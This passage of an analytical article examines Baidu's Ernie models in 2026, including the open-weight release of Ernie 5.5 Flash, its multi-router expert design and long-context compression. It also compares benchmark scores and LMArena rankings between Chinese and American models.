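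A month later, Baidu's management told investors that Ernie would return to the top tier of the AI industry, as TechNode's *Baidu says ERNIE will return to AI's top tier* (2026) reported on August 19. By saying "return", management implicitly admitted that Ernie had left the top tier, less than four months after version 5.1 had led the Chinese companies. Management presented this as a goal, and TechNode gave no date for it.

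Baidu's business did not depend heavily on reaching that goal soon. In the second quarter of 2026, AI-related businesses brought in more than half of its 31.3 billion yuan in revenue, as they had the quarter before. Revenue from renting out graphics processors through its cloud service had grown 283% in a year. Customers can run any company's models on these processors, including Kimi or DeepSeek, so Baidu can profit from popular open models even when they compete with Ernie.

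### Opening the weights again

On November 5, 2026, Baidu released the weights of ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model that had only been through pre-training. On November 24, it released the weights of ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, a version with post-training, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026). The Preview has an Apache 2.0 license, while the Base model has separate terms.

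ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) reports that before Baidu open-sourced the model, Robin Li had repeatedly called open-source AI a "wealth trap" and argued that only closed models made commercial sense. It attributes the change largely to competition from DeepSeek and other open-model developers.

November 2026 was the second time Baidu turned to open weights. It had opened Ernie 4.5 in June 2025, then kept Ernie 5.0 and 5.1 closed. The model it opened in November, Ernie 5.5 Flash, is relatively small, with less than an eighth of Ernie 5.0's reported total parameters. Baidu can publish a model like this to attract developers and still charge for access to its larger ones. Publishing the weights of its strongest model on release, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, would be a clearer break with Li's old position.

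Baidu, however, says it published the Base model so that developers could adapt the weights to their own fields without paying for pre-training, and so that researchers could compare training methods from the same starting point. A researcher could, for example, apply two kinds of reinforcement learning to identical copies and compare the results, which outsiders could not do with Ernie 5.0.

### What Ernie 5.5 Flash changes

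Like Ernie 5.0, the new model is a mixture of experts that balances the load across them by adjusting biases. In each expert layer, it uses ten of 512 experts for each token, plus one that is always active.

The largest change to the experts is in how the model chooses them. Baidu found that a single router's scores only weakly matched how useful the experts actually were, especially in the middle and later layers. The problem tends to persist because an expert that the router passes over doesn't process the token, even if it would have helped, so training produces no result that could correct the choice.

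Ernie 5.5 Flash has several routers in each layer, which start with different settings and score the experts together. An expert can be chosen if one router scores it very highly or if several give it moderate scores. Baidu reports that the combined scores match the experts' usefulness noticeably better than a single router's scores do, with the same number of active experts. This finding probably applies to other single-router models, so Ernie 5.0 may have used its experts less well than its even load suggested, though Baidu doesn't report testing that model.

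The other major change reduces the computing power needed to process long documents. In most layers, the model compresses every 128 tokens into one stored entry and keeps only a short stretch of recent text uncompressed. A million-token document takes up about 7,800 entries there. One layer in seven keeps every token, so the model can still look up an exact word or number from far back. This design raises the limit from Ernie 5.0's 128,000 tokens to a million. However, Baidu pre-trained the model on passages of up to 128,000 tokens, so it would be useful to test it on much longer documents before relying on the full limit.

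According to ChinaTechNews, the Base model outscored other base models of similar active size on several benchmarks in Baidu's tests. It scored 78.4 on MMLU-Pro, 82.3 on HumanEval+ and 81.5 on MBPP+, and beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base on the two programming tests. The finished Ernie 5.0 scored higher on all three, but it had been through post-training, so the comparison is unfair to the new model.

It did slightly worse than DeepSeek's model on SimpleQA, where Ernie 5.0 had beaten all its rivals. A much smaller Ernie would probably lose some of Ernie 5.0's factual recall.

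### Whether it keeps the four modalities

Ernie 5.5 Flash does not seem to continue the omni-modal design. Baidu calls it a "language model" and lists code and long documents among the priorities for its training data. Baidu's introduction to the model doesn't mention images, video or sound. Baidu advertised those abilities prominently in Ernie 5.0, so it would probably have mentioned them if the new model had them.

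The Preview's post-training suggests the same thing, since TechNode reports that Baidu aimed it at programming, agent tasks and knowledge work. Baidu also promotes the model for making 3D objects, but the model makes them through programs such as Blender and computer-aided design software. A language model can operate those programs by writing code, without generating image tokens.

Ernie 5.1 was also reportedly text-only, so Baidu's two main releases after Ernie 5.0 both concentrated on language. Baidu may not have abandoned combining all four modalities, since "Flash" usually indicates a smaller, faster member of a family and a larger Ernie 5.5 could still include them all. It may have put language first because businesses pay for coding and agents. But if training on pictures and sound had clearly improved the model's text, as Baidu's argument for a shared network suggests it might, Baidu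 would have had a good reason to keep them even in a model meant mainly for writing and code.

### Where the Chinese companies stand now

Kimi K3 ranked 19th for text in HelloGitHub's *October 2026 LM Ranking* (2026), with 1,488 points from about 36,800 votes. The other 19 models in the top 20 came from Google, Anthropic and Meta.

LMArena's ranking of November 22 had no Chinese model in the top 15. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro had 1,481 points, Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash had 1,476 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 1,458. LMArena named all three among the models with the best score for their cost. A typical task cost about one cent with MiMo-V2.6-Pro and five cents with the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

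Baidu has slipped behind at least Moonshot. Ernie 5.1 was outside the top 20 in October, and neither it nor Ernie 5.5 Flash was in the top 15 in November. Baidu had not yet made the return its management promised on this measure, although it had finished post-training Ernie 5.5 Flash only that month. Moonshot had already moved on to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which LMArena added to its website-building and agent leaderboards in late October.

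### The gap to the American models

In January, the American model Gemini 3 Pro led Ernie by 29 points, so voters would have preferred it to Ernie 54% of the time. In October, Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,528 points and led Kimi K3 by 40, so voters would have preferred it to Kimi 56% of the time.

The gap was probably wider in between. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives March scores of 1,503 for Anthropic's best model and 1,449 for Alibaba's, a difference of 54 points. Alibaba may not have had the best Chinese model then, because GLM-5 had entered with 1,452 in February. Anthropic's lead over that score was still 51 points, which corresponds to winning 57% of the votes.

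The American lead in March was far larger than the margins of error, so the Stanford report's conclusion that the performance gap between the United States and China has "effectively closed" is too strong as a statement about who leads. It is a fair description for someone choosing a chatbot, since a preference of 57% to 43% is hard to notice in everyday use.

The best Chinese model fell from eighth to 19th after January, but this drop in rank makes the change look larger than it is. MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026) notes that the differences in score between first and tenth place are often statistically insignificant. American companies also have many versions of their models near the top, and each one pushes a Chinese model below it down a place, even if the Chinese model's score stays the same. Anthropic alone had nine of the top 15 places in October.

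The gap to Gemini 3 Pro may also have appeared to widen from 29 to 40 points partly because Ernie's January score was high by chance. If its true score then was about 1,450, the gap was already close to 40.

In text chat, the best Chinese model was at least five months behind Anthropic both when it was ERNIE 5.0 and when it was Kimi K3, so the gap in time has hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, now ranks slightly above ERNIE-5.0-0110, which reached LMArena five months later. Claude Opus 4.6, which LMArena listed in February 2026, ranked above Kimi K3 in October, though Moonshot released Kimi K3 five months after Opus 4.6. Kimi K3 briefly put a Chinese company ahead, but only in coding.
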